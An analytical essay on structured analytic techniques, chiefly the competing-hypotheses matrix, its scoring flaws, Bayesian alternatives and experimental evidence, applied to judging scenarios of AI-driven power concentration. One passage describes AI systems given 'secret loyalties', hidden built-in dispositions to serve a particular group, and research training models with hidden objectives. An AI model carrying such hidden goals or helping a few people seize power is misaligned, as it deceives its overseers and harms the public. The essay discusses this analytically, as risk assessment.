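# Using structured analytic techniques to judge long-range scenarios of AI-driven power concentration

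## The techniques, confirmation bias, and the question about AI and power

Structured analytic techniques are written, step-by-step procedures that make an analyst's reasoning visible and open to challenge. Intelligence agencies teach them for questions where the evidence is patchy and the people reading it already hold a view. One such question is whether advanced AI will let a very small number of people hold nearly all important power. Two well-informed people can read the same reports about it and each become surer of what they already thought, so more reports may well widen their disagreement. For example, if an AI company wins a defence contract or a laboratory keeps its best model to itself, one reader may see control passing into a few hands, while the other sees ordinary procurement and caution in a world where courts, rivals and voters still count for a lot.

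An argument like that is hard to settle while the reasoning stays in people's heads. If both of them write it out in the same steps, they can at least find the step where they disagree, such as an alternative that one of them never considered, or a report that one reads as damning and the other as routine. *Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community*, a 2017 report by Artner, Girven and Bruce for the research organisation RAND, describes a similar hope that analysts who make their reasoning conscious and visible should make fewer of the errors that go unnoticed when they rely on intuition.

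### Three families of technique

The US government's standard handbook is the CIA's *A Tradecraft Primer* (2009), which sorts twelve techniques into three families.

Diagnostic techniques bring assumptions and arguments into the open. The best known is the competing-hypotheses matrix, a table that sets rival explanations against items of evidence. Contrarian techniques challenge whatever view currently prevails. In devil's advocacy, for example, one person argues against the favoured conclusion regardless of what they believe. The practice is much older than the CIA: *Smart savvy insightful analytic tradecraft to enable homeland security* traces it to 1587, when the Vatican appointed an official to argue against each candidate for sainthood. Imaginative techniques are for finding possibilities that nobody has yet put on the list. Red-team analysis belongs here in the handbook's scheme, because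 the red team is a group that sets aside its own outlook and reasons as an adversary would. (People also use "red team" for a group whose job is to attack a finished conclusion.)

### How the techniques became standard

Most of this goes back to Richards Heuer, a CIA officer whose *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999) collected papers on how people reason from incomplete and ambiguous information. Colleagues had known the work for years by then, and according to the book's foreword, many CIA officers were sceptical of such treatises. In the chapter *Keeping an Open Mind*, Heuer writes that a mind-set is unavoidable, distils everything analysts think they know about a subject, shapes how they see new information, and resists change. If that is right, telling analysts to be open-minded will not achieve much, but a procedure that makes them write down the alternatives might.

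For a long time the techniques were optional. Fishbein and Treverton (2004), writing for the CIA's Kent Center, reported that agencies used "alternative analysis", the older name for many of them, only sporadically and usually as a supplement to their main analysis, and judged that it had not been particularly effective.

Two failures changed the agencies' habits: the attacks of September 2001 and the mistaken belief that Iraq held weapons of mass destruction. A national commission investigated each. The Senate's intelligence committee was just as harsh on Iraq, concluding that most of the major judgments in the official estimate of October 2002 either overstated the underlying reporting or were not supported by it (quoted by RAND).

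Congress responded with the *Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act of 2004*. Section 1017 requires a process for ensuring that agencies conduct "alternative analysis", which the Act equates with red-team analysis, but only "as appropriate". Section 1019 calls for "the standards of proper analytic tradecraft". Neither section mentions structured analytic techniques, although histories often credit the Act with making them compulsory, and *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy* (Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami, 2018) states that it mandated them. The agencies themselves chose to use the techniques, and by March 2008 the Defense Intelligence Agency described them in *A Tradecraft Primer* (2008) as the core content of its foundation courses for analysts.

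Hardly anyone had checked whether the techniques worked. Mandel and colleagues say that agencies adopted most of them because they looked sound and because the agencies believed an imperfect method must be better than nothing. They also point out that the 2009 handbook calls the matrix "a highly effective technique" for large amounts of data but cites no evidence for this. Heuer noted in 2009 that no part of the US intelligence community had the charter or the resources to run systematic tests. When Artner and colleagues interviewed managers and analysts in 2014, they found no agency that routinely measured how the techniques affected the quality of its analysis.

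In their own pilot review of a small sample of intelligence publications, the minority that used structured techniques covered a wider range of possible outcomes than the others. This is some evidence for the techniques, but analysts who already think broadly may be more likely to use them, and the review did not check whose judgments came true. The techniques are still in use. *Aligning Forecasting Methods to Support Intelligence Community Analytic Tradecraft* (Stebbins, Dictus and Gistaro, 2026) takes them as given and argues for fitting forecasting methods around them.

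### Confirmation bias in four parts

The techniques are best known for targeting confirmation bias, which means favouring an existing belief when seeking, weighing or interpreting evidence. Mandel and colleagues reasonably call it a "highly equivocal notion", since the definition covers several habits that need not occur together. At least four are worth separating, because a researcher would measure each differently.

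- Ignoring alternatives. The analyst never puts a rival explanation on the table. A researcher can ask people to list the possible explanations before they see any evidence, and count how many plausible ones they leave out.
- Searching one-sidedly. The analyst looks mainly where support is likely to turn up. Here the thing to record is which documents people ask for when some would help their view and others would hurt it.
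- Counting only supporting evidence. The analyst has seen both kinds and gives weight to one. To detect this, a researcher hands out items of equal strength on each side and compares the weights that people give them.
- Failing to revise when support collapses. A report persuades the analyst, the report turns out to be a forgery, and the belief stays where it was. The CIA handbook includes this among the biases it warns about. The measurement is the gap between the belief after the retraction and the belief before the report arrived.

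A technique can help with one of these habits without changing the others. The matrix makes the analyst list alternatives and consider the evidence against each. It doesn't affect which evidence the analyst chose to collect, and a discredited report stays in the matrix until someone removes it. A claim that a technique "reduces confirmation bias" is therefore hard to use unless we know which habit changed.

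The National Research Council's *Intelligence Analysis for Tomorrow* (2011) describes a further problem with groups, in which a team settles early on one hypothesis and then gathers or interprets data to suit it. Each member may be weighing the collected evidence quite fairly by that stage, but the team has already made the mistake of no longer looking for alternatives.

### What even-handed weighing looks like

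To judge whether someone has weighed evidence one-sidedly, an assessor needs a standard for weighing it fairly, and probability theory supplies one. The simple example of a car that will not start is enough to illustrate this standard.

Suppose a car won't start because of either a flat battery or a broken starter motor, but not both. The *prior* is the probability of a hypothesis before counting the evidence in hand, and it should come from a base rate where one exists. If a garage has recorded three flat batteries for every broken starter, the prior for a flat battery is 75%, or odds of 3 to 1.

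Now the driver switches on the headlights and they are dim. How much that should matter depends on the *likelihood ratio*: the probability of the evidence under one hypothesis divided by its probability under the other. If the lights are dim in 90% of flat-battery cases and 15% of broken-starter cases, the ratio is 0.90 / 0.15 = 6. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities, then takes one line:

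new odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio = 3 × 6 = 18 to 1

That gives the battery a probability of about 95%. Bright headlights would have had a ratio of 0.10 / 0.85, or roughly 0.12, and would have lowered that probability to about 26%.

*Diagnostic evidence* is evidence that is much more likely if one hypothesis is true than if another is, so its ratio is far from 1. The headlights are diagnostic, but the car's failure to start is not, because it was certain under both hypotheses. It fits the battery theory without supporting it. People often mistake this kind of fit for support in more serious cases. The National Research Council gives the example of a government that recalls its diplomats or puts its forces on alert, which it might do because it intends to attack or because it hopes to prevent an attack. An analyst who already expects war can count the alert as confirmation without asking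 how likely it would be if the government did not intend to attack.

The same arithmetic helps explain the quarrel between the two readers. If a second driver starts with odds of 1 to 3 for the battery, and both drivers accept the ratio of 6, the first ends at 18 to 1 and the second at 2 to 1. They still disagree about how sure to be, but both now think the battery is more likely than they did before. When people are comparing two hypotheses and agree on the likelihood ratio, the same piece of evidence cannot move them in opposite directions. So when two people read the same reports about AI and each grows surer of the opposite conclusion, either they assign different ratios to some of the reports or they are giving weight to different ones. A disagreement over ratios may be reasonable, since one of them might have good grounds to distrust a source. But they can identify that disagreement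 and argue about it, which they can't do with the accusation "you only see what you want to see".

### Why less bias may not mean more accuracy

An analyst with less confirmation bias is not necessarily closer to the truth. In the garage example, a driver who always blames the battery, whatever the evidence, is biased but still right in three cases out of four, because the bias happens to favor the more common fault. A neutral driver who ignores the records and gives both causes an equal chance avoids that bias but also discards a good prior, and so will be right only about half the time on cars whose headlights nobody can check.

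A procedure can also introduce some errors while removing others, for instance by treating weak and strong evidence alike. Mandel and colleagues found that analysts who used the matrix were better than a comparison group at judging which evidence was useful, but slightly worse at judging probabilities.

Defenders of the techniques can justify them on grounds other than accuracy. In *Structured intelligence analysis for the modern military*, Gustafson argues that their main value is reasoning that others can inspect and defend. Even if the gains in accuracy are modest, a structured assessment leaves a record that reviewers can compare with events and revise. This seems right, but much of the benefit comes only after that comparison is possible, which may take a very long time for questions about AI and power.

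### Extreme power concentration, and why it is hard to assess

Extreme power concentration is a state in which a very small number of people make all the important decisions about the future, without effective checks. The fullest short account of how AI might bring it about is *Extreme power concentration*, a 2025 article by the researcher Rose Hadshar for the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours. Great wealth in few hands does not meet the definition, and neither does a dictatorship in one country, because no single institution makes all the important decisions today, "not even the most powerful government in the world", as Hadshar notes. The article covers only people holding power, and leaves AI systems that take power for themselves to a separate discussion. Its routes to concentration involve seizures of government, overwhelming wealth and interference with what the public can find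 out, though Hadshar accepts that power might stay distributed anyway. Four features of the question make it unusually hard to judge.

AI-driven power concentration has no close precedent, so an assessor has no record of similar cases from which to take a base rate. Among the nearest cases, small forces have sometimes taken over a state, as when sixty troops deposed the president of Dahomey (now Benin) in 1967, but mature democracies almost never suffer coups. An assessor who starts from the first kind of case will get a much higher prior than one who starts from the second. Both kinds also concern control of a single government, which 80,000 Hours treats as at most a step toward such concentration. Economic precedents are even more distant. The 80,000 Hours article puts the revenue of Walmart, the largest company by revenue, at about 0.6% of world output.

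Feedback will come decades late, if it comes at all. 80,000 Hours cites a survey in which AI researchers gave even odds that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047 and that all occupations would be automated by 2116. Several heads of AI companies expect human-level systems within a few years, which would shorten the wait. But because power could always become concentrated later, a forecast that it will stay distributed can never be confirmed, and a forecast of concentration with no date can never be refuted. Forecasters learn very little under such conditions. The National Research Council lists ambiguous forecasts among the causes of overconfidence, since people can later interpret them in their own favor. It adds that experts do no better than novices on poorly structured problems, and that even experienced stock analysts, who get daily feedback from the market, often pick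 shares little better than chance would.

Anyone using AI to gather power would have reason to hide it. An 80,000 Hours article describes how AI systems could help through secret loyalties, which are hidden dispositions, built into the systems, to serve a particular person or group. Researchers have trained systems with hidden objectives as a proof of concept, though the article calls these examples basic and easy to detect. If a plot would leave no visible trace, then seeing no trace is about as likely with a plot as without one, so the likelihood ratio is close to one and the lack of a trace is almost no evidence either way. Secrecy is also weak evidence, because companies guard sensitive technical information for ordinary reasons. People who believe there is a plot may treat the lack of evidence as proof, while doubters may count it against a plot even when nobody was in a position to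 collect any. An audit helps only if the auditors had enough access to find a secret loyalty if there was one.

Finally, the assessors have a stake in the answer. 80,000 Hours ranks AI-driven power concentration among the world's most pressing problems and encourages people to work on it, and it knows of only a few dozen people working to reduce the risk. Hadshar, announcing its article on the problem in *New 80k problem profile*, called the article "one of the only write-ups there is" on the risk as a whole. In a field that small, the people best placed to judge the scenarios are often those who write them, and their jobs and reputations are tied to the subject. AI companies and the officials who buy from them also have money and authority that depend on the view that existing checks will hold. None of this shows that either camp is wrong, but an assessor who discounts one camp's claims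 for self-interest should discount the other's equally.

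## How the competing-hypotheses matrix works and where its arithmetic goes wrong

The competing-hypotheses matrix is part of a method called Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH), which leaves a record of who assumed what. That record helps when both camps have a stake in the answer. The method comes from Heuer, whose 1999 book grew out of articles he wrote for internal CIA use between 1978 and 1986. The book's chapter of the same name recommends ACH especially for controversial issues, where analysts may later have to show what they considered.

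Heuer complains that in ordinary analysis people pick the answer they suspect, look for evidence that supports it, and stop once they find some. Much of that evidence would have supported other answers equally well. In analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH), the analyst weighs several explanations at once, using a table because few people can keep five hypotheses and twenty reports in their heads.

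### The eight steps

1. Write down every hypothesis worth examining. Heuer wants a group of people with different backgrounds to do this, and to collect even remote possibilities before anyone judges them. An unproven hypothesis, which merely lacks evidence so far, stays on the list until there is positive evidence against it. Deception by an adversary is the typical case, since a competent deception leaves little to find. If there are more than seven hypotheses, he suggests grouping some of them.

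2. List the significant evidence and arguments for and against each one. The list includes the analyst's own assumptions about, say, a government's intentions, because these often drive the verdict. It also includes things that are missing. For each hypothesis, the analyst asks what they should expect to see if it were true. If they don't see it, they ask whether it never happened, somebody hid it, or nobody looked.

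3. Draw the table, with hypotheses across the top and evidence down the side, and fill it in one row at a time. Each cell records whether the item is consistent with the hypothesis, inconsistent with it or irrelevant to it. Heuer's sample matrix asks whether Iraq would retaliate for the American bombing of its intelligence headquarters in 1993, using evidence he invented for the purpose. Saddam Hussein's public statement gets the same mark in every column, because he might say anything whatever he planned. More frequent radio broadcasts to Iraqi agents get different marks, because they are likelier if Iraq is preparing to strike.

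4. Revise the table. The analyst rewords, adds or merges hypotheses, and adds a row for anything that is influencing their thinking but isn't there yet. They delete rows that do not help to tell the hypotheses apart, and keep those in a separate list.

5. Write a tentative ranking. The analyst now works down the columns, looking for reasons to reject each hypothesis. The one with the fewest minuses is probably the most likely, and the pluses matter far less.

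6. Note the few items on which the ranking depends, and what would follow if each were wrong, misleading or planted. This may mean going back to an original document that the analyst knows only from somebody's summary.

7. Write the report, giving the relative likelihood of all the hypotheses and the reasons for rejecting the losers. Heuer points out that "probably true" could mean anything from a 55% to an 85% chance.

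8. List indicators, which are observable events, named in advance, that would raise or lower the probability of a hypothesis. An analyst who has committed to them on paper will find it harder to explain them away later.

Most of this advice is sensible and doesn't involve adding up scores. The problems are mainly in steps 3 to 5.

### The score

Heuer's chapter lets analysts choose their own notation and calls the count of minuses "only a rough ranking". Later versions of the method turned that count into a formula. Mandel and colleagues give the usual scale: −2 for highly inconsistent, −1 for inconsistent, 0 for neutral or not applicable, +1 for consistent and +2 for highly consistent. The analyst adds up only the negative numbers in each hypothesis's column, and the hypothesis whose total is closest to zero ranks first.

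*ACH0* (Heuer, Good and colleagues, 2004) describes an early computer program that does the same. The program subtracts one point from a hypothesis for each "inconsistent" mark and two for each "very inconsistent" mark, and ignores all other entries. The analyst can double the deduction for weighty evidence or halve it for flimsy evidence.

Heuer had a reason for playing down the pluses. Anyone can draw up a long list of evidence that is consistent with almost any reasonable hypothesis, much as the car's failure to start was consistent with both faults in the garage example. But the rule discards good evidence along with the padding. Mandel and colleagues show this with five items of evidence and two hypotheses:

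| | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 | Item 4 | Item 5 | Sum of negatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis A | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | −2 | −2 |
| Hypothesis B | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 | −1 |

B wins. Four of the five items fit A better than they fit B, and none of that affects the totals.

Whether A is more likely than B depends on what the marks stand for. Suppose +2 means the evidence had a 90% chance of appearing if the hypothesis is true, and the lower marks mean 70%, 50%, 30% and 10%. If the items are independent, the chance of seeing all five under A is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1, or about 0.066. Under B it is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3, or about 0.026. The evidence then favours A by about 2.5 to 1. But if −2 meant a 1% chance, the chance under A would fall to about 0.0066, and the evidence would favour B by about 4 to 1. The tally is therefore right only if the fifth item is unlikely enough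 under A, and a −2 doesn't record how unlikely it is.

### The appeal to Popper

The usual justification for adding up only the evidence against a hypothesis comes from the philosopher Karl Popper. In *Applying Epistemology to Analysis*, an article in the CIA's journal, Niemoczynski (2025) quotes Heuer's later co-author Randolph Pherson, who calls ACH "the application of Karl Popper's philosophy of science" to intelligence.

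Popper's argument is about universal claims. No number of white swans can prove that all swans are white, but a single black one refutes it. The reverse holds for claims that something exists. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* points out that no search can definitively refute the claim that unicorns exist, because failing to see one in a particular place does not show that there are none elsewhere.

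Intelligence analysts rarely assess universal claims. Mandel and colleagues give the example "Iran is developing a nuclear weapon", which is about one country at one time. If an inspector finds an empty building, the probability of this hypothesis falls, but not to zero, because the work may be going on elsewhere or the inspector may have missed something. Evidence for the hypothesis raises its probability by the same rule, so there is no reason to add up one kind of evidence and discard the other.

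The tally also departs from falsification. For Popper, a theory that survives a test has only avoided refutation for now. Niemoczynski objects that ACH instead treats the least-refuted hypothesis as the most likely. In the program's point system, a "very inconsistent" mark on the weightiest kind of evidence takes four points off a hypothesis, the same as four ordinary inconsistencies of medium weight. A hypothesis that one finding all but rules out can therefore rank above a rival with a handful of minor inconsistencies, which conflicts with Popper's approach.

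The sound part of Popper's argument also holds in ordinary probability. If a piece of evidence is impossible under a hypothesis, its likelihood under that hypothesis is zero, so the product of the likelihoods is also zero, however strongly other evidence supports the hypothesis. Near-impossible evidence has nearly the same effect.

Niemoczynski's main example is Indian nuclear testing. If India could have hidden a test, seeing no sign of one refutes nothing. This is correct, but Heuer made much the same point about India. American intelligence reported no indication of a test before India's 1998 tests, and Heuer argues that the analysts should have listed "planning to test and hiding it" as a hypothesis, then asked what they could expect to see if it were true. Niemoczynski's criticism therefore applies more to the tally than to Heuer's eight steps.

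Niemoczynski proposes a replacement matrix in which analysts rate how well each hypothesis fits each item of evidence, from 1 to 5, and add up the ratings. In a made-up case with ambiguous tremors, concealed testing by India gets 20 points, natural seismic activity 15 and no testing 11, whereas Niemoczynski's version of ACH would rank natural activity first. Counting supporting evidence again is an improvement. But "fit" is defined no more clearly than "consistent", and the scores still leave out how probable each hypothesis was to begin with. The hypotheses in a matrix also need to be exclusive and exhaustive, so that exactly one is true, and two of these overlap. If the tremors are natural and India is not testing, both "natural seismic activity" and "no testing" are true.

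### The four tribes

Mandel and colleagues wrote a problem with a calculable answer and gave it to fifty British intelligence analysts, few of whom ranked the hypotheses correctly. The scenario appears in *The “analysis of competing hypotheses” in intelligence analysis* (Dhami, Belton and Mandel, 2019). A government has captured a randomly chosen man from the fictitious region of Zuma and wants to know which of four tribes he belongs to. The Acanda make up 5% of the population, the Bango 20%, the Conda 30% and the Dengo 45%. A truth serum ensures that he answers his captors accurately.

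The analysts learned how common each of twelve features is in each tribe, and whether the prisoner has it. If he has the feature, the probability to use is the published percentage. If he lacks it, the probability is one minus that percentage. For example, 90% of Acanda practise a religion and the prisoner does not, so the Acanda entry is 0.10. The complete matrix looks like this:

| What is known about the prisoner | Acanda | Bango | Conda | Dengo |
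|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 40 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Uses social media | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Speaks Zebin | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Employed | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Does not practise a religion | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Not from a large family | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Not educated to age 16 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Not of high social status | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
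| Speaks Zimban | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| No political affiliation | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Wears traditional clothing | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Not fair-skinned | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Product of the column, in millionths | 9.27 | 4.12 | 8.54 | 3.80 |
| Base rate | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| Product × base rate, in millionths | 0.46 | 0.82 | 2.56 | 1.71 |
| **Probability of the tribe** | **8%** | **15%** | **46%** | **31%** |
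| Probability if all base rates were equal | 36% | 16% | 33% | 15% |

The calculation is Bayes' rule with four hypotheses instead of two. If the features are independent within each tribe, multiplying the twelve numbers in a tribe's column gives the probability that a member of that tribe would match all the facts. Multiplying that product by the base rate accounts for the tribe's size. The four results add up to 5.56 millionths, and dividing each by that total gives the tribes' probabilities, which match those Dhami and colleagues publish.

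A reader can check this by hand by grouping the rows. The fifth to eighth rows repeat the numbers of the first four, and the eight together favour the Conda and Dengo over the other two tribes by a factor of 1.44. Zimban and political affiliation cancel out because their product is 0.1875 in every column. The remaining two rows, clothing and skin colour, multiply to 0.5625 for the Acanda, 0.25 for the Bango, 0.36 for the Conda and 0.16 for the Dengo.

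The prisoner is most probably Conda. But if the analyst leaves out the base rates, and so treats the four tribes as equally large, Acanda becomes more probable, at 36% to Conda's 33%. The evidence alone fits an Acanda slightly better, by 9.27 to 8.54, but that 9% advantage is too small to offset the six Conda for every Acanda in Zuma. The standard tally leaves out base rates. Dhami and colleagues note that it departs from Bayes' rule when the hypotheses have very unequal prior probabilities, as they do here. A careful analyst could add the tribes' sizes as a thirteenth row, but the eight steps don't include this.

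Leaving out base rates explains only part of the tally's failure on this problem. Suppose an analyst marks a probability of 0.10 as −2 and 0.25 as −1, and treats 0.40 or more as not inconsistent. Every tribe has two entries of 0.10 and three of 0.25, so all four tie at −7. The clothing and skin-colour rows, which separate the Acanda from the Bango and the Conda from the Dengo, contain no negative marks.

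### Probabilities in the cells

Heuer's own chapter contains the repair. In step 3, he suggests that an analyst may sometimes want to replace the plus or minus in each cell with the probability of seeing that evidence if the hypothesis were true. The tribe table is a matrix filled in this way. The analyst multiplies the probabilities in each column together, multiplies the result by that hypothesis's prior, and divides by the sum across all columns. Several other objections to the matrix become manageable once the cells hold probabilities.

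One objection is that nobody has defined "consistent". *Correcting Judgment Correctives in National Security Intelligence* (Mandel and Tetlock, 2018) lists several possible meanings, including how probable the evidence is if the hypothesis is true, how probable the hypothesis is given the evidence, and how alike the two seem. These can lead to opposite marks. Of the Conda, 90% are under 40, so an analyst using the first meaning would call the prisoner's age highly consistent with his being Conda. But only 39% of Zumans under 40 are Conda, so an analyst using the second meaning might mark the same cell as mildly inconsistent. Heuer's question is how likely the evidence would be if the hypothesis were true, so the mark should be based on the 90% figure.

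Evidence that is not independent is harder to handle. Two newspaper reports based on the same leaked memo are closer to one piece of evidence than two, but they occupy two rows in the matrix and can count against a hypothesis twice. Heuer and colleagues warned users of their program that entering dependent evidence could produce misleading guidance. Karvetski and Mandel (2020), in *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence*, report that ACH gives analysts no guidance on how to handle such evidence, and that people using the method in an earlier experiment tended to rate two perfectly correlated facts as if they were separate.

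In the tribe problem, this could change which tribe ranks first. Suppose all Zumans under 40 have given up religion and everyone older practises it, which the published percentages allow. Once the analyst knows that the prisoner is under 40, his lack of religion is certain whatever his tribe, so that row should read 1.00 for every tribe. The Bango then lead with 47%, followed by the Acanda with 26%, while the Conda fall to 16%. Dhami and colleagues acknowledge that the problem does not require the features to be independent, though they found no sign that the analysts had considered links between them.

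To correct for this, analysts can estimate how probable each new item is if the hypothesis is true *and given the rows already filled in*. For the second newspaper, that probability will be close to 1 in every column. These estimates take judgment and become laborious in a long table, so analysts may do better to merge closely related items into one row before they start.

Another problem arises in step 4, where analysts delete weak evidence by eye. The CIA's 2009 handbook, as Mandel and colleagues quote it, allows them to treat evidence as unimportant if it "could support more than one or indeed all hypotheses". Evidence that supports all the hypotheses equally is useless, but evidence that supports more than one may be excellent. For example, the prisoner's age fits two of the four tribes equally well, and is nine times as probable under either of them as under the other two.

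Even weak rows can matter in combination. In the clothing and skin colour rows, no tribe's figure is as much as twice another's, yet deleting both rows puts the Dengo ahead of the Conda by 49% to 32%. Each of the four tribes has now come out on top once, depending on whether the analyst leaves out the base rates, overlooks a link between two facts or deletes two weak ones. When the cells contain probabilities, the analyst doesn't need to delete any rows, because a row with the same number in every column multiplies each hypothesis equally and has no effect after dividing by the total.

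Step 6 also becomes more exact, because an analyst can calculate how wrong the clothing survey would have to be to change the conclusion. The Conda lead the Dengo by 3 to 2, and the two would be tied if 40% of Conda wore traditional clothing instead of 60%.

The serious objection to replacing the count with probabilities is practical. Heuer and colleagues argue that sound probability calculations need "copious amounts of information" that analysts seldom have, and that a simple count at least avoids a false sense of precision. Real cases do not come with a table of the relevant frequencies. An analyst asked how likely a government planning an attack would be to recall its ambassador has to guess at least part of the answer.

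That is a fair warning about writing 0.37 in a cell, but a weak defence of the tally, because a −2 is also a guess, and nobody has defined what it means. The likelihood version also needs less precision than it seems to. Only the ratios within a row affect the result, so an analyst can compare two hypotheses by estimating, for example, that a recall is about three times as likely before an attack as otherwise. If they can say only "between two and five times", they can run the calculation at both ends and see whether the ranking changes. If it does, they cannot settle the order from this evidence.

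The 2004 program offered a compromise that multiplied scores instead of adding them. An ordinary inconsistency multiplied a hypothesis's score by 0.85 and a strong one by about 0.72, and the program scaled the results to add up to 100%. Although this method resembles Bayes' rule, its designers said it was not a true Bayesian model. It still ignored all supporting evidence, and even the most damaging entry only cut a score roughly in half. The percentages may well have been more misleading than a simple count, because readers would naturally take them for probabilities.

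### What the matrix is good for without its tally

The matrix is still useful without a total score. The analyst has to list alternative hypotheses to draw the columns, and the blank cells under an unfashionable one are a reminder to think about it. Heuer considers the extra time analysts spend on less likely explanations one of the method's main advantages.

The table is also a record that other people can inspect. Two analysts who compare tables of plain marks might learn only that one wrote "consistent" where the other wrote "inconsistent". If they had entered probabilities instead, they might see that one thinks the evidence is five times as likely under the first hypothesis as under the second, while the other thinks it is equally likely under both.

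However, the record depends on the honesty of the analyst who fills it in. Heuer writes that "You, not the matrix, must make the decision", and tells analysts who disagree with the result to add whatever factors they left out. This is reasonable when they have forgotten something, but it also lets them keep adding rows until the matrix supports their view, so a reviewer would benefit from seeing the earlier drafts.

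The first step, listing the hypotheses, matters more than the choice of scoring rule, because no arithmetic can make up for a missing column. If the prisoner came from a fifth tribe that nobody had listed, the calculation would still give the Conda 46%, because dividing by the total splits all of the probability among the hypotheses in the table.

In a 2010 email that Mandel and Tetlock quote, Heuer asked whether "common sense judgment" was not enough to show that analysts do better when they start from a set of hypotheses and assess the inconsistency of evidence. The case for starting from a set of hypotheses is much stronger than the case for assessing inconsistency, and it does not depend on the tally. Heuer also wrote that he would be inclined to ignore any experiment that did not replicate exactly how intelligence agencies use ACH, which is odd because he had spent years warning analysts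 about confirmation bias.

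## Does the matrix reduce confirmation bias? The experiments

Few experiments had tested Heuer's method when he wrote that email in 2010, and one of the earliest had favoured it. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Rethinking Intelligence Analysis* (2006), Robert Folker, a US Air Force sergeant, compared ACH with less formal approaches in a January 2000 paper and found that ACH offered a significant advantage.

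Later results have mostly been disappointing. Wilcox and Mandel (2024), in *Critical review of the Analysis of Competing Hypotheses technique*, found seven articles describing six experiments. They concluded that the method as a whole does little or nothing to improve judgment and may even harm it, although parts of it might help. The experiments support that conclusion fairly well for weighing evidence against hypotheses that somebody else has already written down, but there is much less evidence about the method's other uses. Mandel co-authored several of the ACH experiments, so it matters whether unconnected teams got similar results.

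### Small early studies

To test whether a technique reduces a bias, researchers first need people who show the bias. They usually hand out evidence in stages, with a first batch that favours one hypothesis and later batches that don't. People who read the later evidence as support for their first choice show confirmation bias.

Lehner and colleagues tested this in 2008 with 24 people, some of whom had experience in analysis. According to Dhami and colleagues, the researchers measured bias as the correlation between how confident people were in their initial hypothesis and how strongly they thought later evidence supported it. Someone who judges each new item on its merits should show no such correlation. ACH weakened the correlation among the novices but not among the experienced participants, partly because these participants showed less bias to begin with. It did not seem to make people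 readier to switch hypotheses.

This is the result most often cited in the method's favour, but it is fragile. Lehner's team split the 24 participants across four conditions, about six in each, so one or two unusual people could have produced the whole pattern. Some of the participants assigned to work without ACH already knew it and may have used it anyway.

Convertino and colleagues, also in 2008, had nine groups of three students work together on a shared version of ACH. Every group showed confirmation bias, and it was stronger in groups whose members started out with similar beliefs. Since all nine groups used ACH, the experiment can't show whether the bias would have been worse without it. But the difference between groups is a reason to recruit people who start out disagreeing.

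Whitesmith tested the version of ACH that British analysts learn and found no significant effect. Karvetski and Mandel report that the method reduced neither confirmation bias nor serial-position effects, in which an item's place in the sequence changes how much weight it gets. *The analysis of competing hypotheses and expert witness testimony* (Otzipka and Volbert, 2026) reports another of Whitesmith's findings, that confirmation bias affected the scores people entered in the matrix. If so, the matrix can hardly correct the bias, because the scores already contain it.

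### The trial with fifty British analysts

The most informative experiment used fifty analysts in training at a British intelligence organisation, who had on average 14 months' experience in the job. The researchers assigned half of them at random to a half-day course in ACH and told them to use it. The other half took the course after the experiment. Everyone then worked on the problem of the captured man and the four tribes, with pen and paper. Dhami and colleagues coded what the analysts wrote down while solving it:

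| | ACH group | Control group |
|---|---|---|
| Named all four tribes as hypotheses | 23 of 25 | 25 of 25 |
| Identified all twelve facts as relevant | 23 of 25 | 17 of 25 |
| Considered how diagnostic the facts were | 20 of 25 | 8 of 25 |
| Used the base rates | 3 of 25 | 13 of 25 |
| Counted only supporting evidence | 1 of 25 | 4 of 20 |
| Counted only inconsistent evidence | 5 of 25 | 0 of 20 |
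| Counted both kinds | 19 of 25 | 16 of 20 |
| Checked how far the conclusion depended on assumptions | 15 of 25 | 1 of 25 |
| Reached a conclusion that matched their own earlier scoring | 16 of 25 | 16 of 16 |
| Ranked two or more tribes as equally likely | 20 of 25 | 3 of 16 |
| Chose the likeliest tribe | 9 of 25 | 8 of 24 |

(Some totals are below 25 because not every control analyst wrote enough for the researchers to judge.)

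The two groups did equally badly at choosing the right tribe. The analysts were right about one time in three, compared with one in four for random guessing, although they had every relevant number. The groups were too small to show that the method makes no difference. A rough 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 24 percentage points in the control group's favour to 29 points in favour of ACH. The trial can rule out a very large change in accuracy, but it could have missed a useful improvement or a worrying decline.

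The clearest harm is that hardly anyone in the ACH group took base rates into account, while about half of the control group did. An analyst following eight steps may well assume that anything the steps leave out doesn't matter, but in this task the base rates determine which tribe ranks first. Still, considering base rates did not lead more of the control group to the right answer.

Only five of the 25 ACH users followed the rule of counting only inconsistent evidence, even though they had just learned it and had the instructions in front of them. Most also counted consistent evidence, which is more sensible. Following the rule would probably not have helped them, because on this problem a plausible way of marking the cells gives all four tribes the same total, and 20 of the 25 ended up with ties. This weakens the objection that the method never got a proper test. The value of training to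 an agency also depends on what its analysts do afterwards, and here they mixed ACH with their own ideas.

Agencies also use their own versions of ACH. Dhami and colleagues point out that UK Defence Intelligence, in its manual, tells analysts to score how likely the evidence would be under each hypothesis, from 0 for less than 10% up to 4 for more than 75%, and add up the scores. Unlike Heuer's rule, this method uses supporting evidence, but it is also called ACH. A result for one organisation's version may therefore not apply to another's.

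The method did help with judging evidence. After the task, the analysts rated how useful each of the twelve facts was, and Mandel and colleagues compared the ratings with a mathematical measure of how much each fact improves the chance of picking the right tribe. The average correlation was 0.68 in the ACH group and 0.17 in the control group, a large difference and too large to put down to chance.

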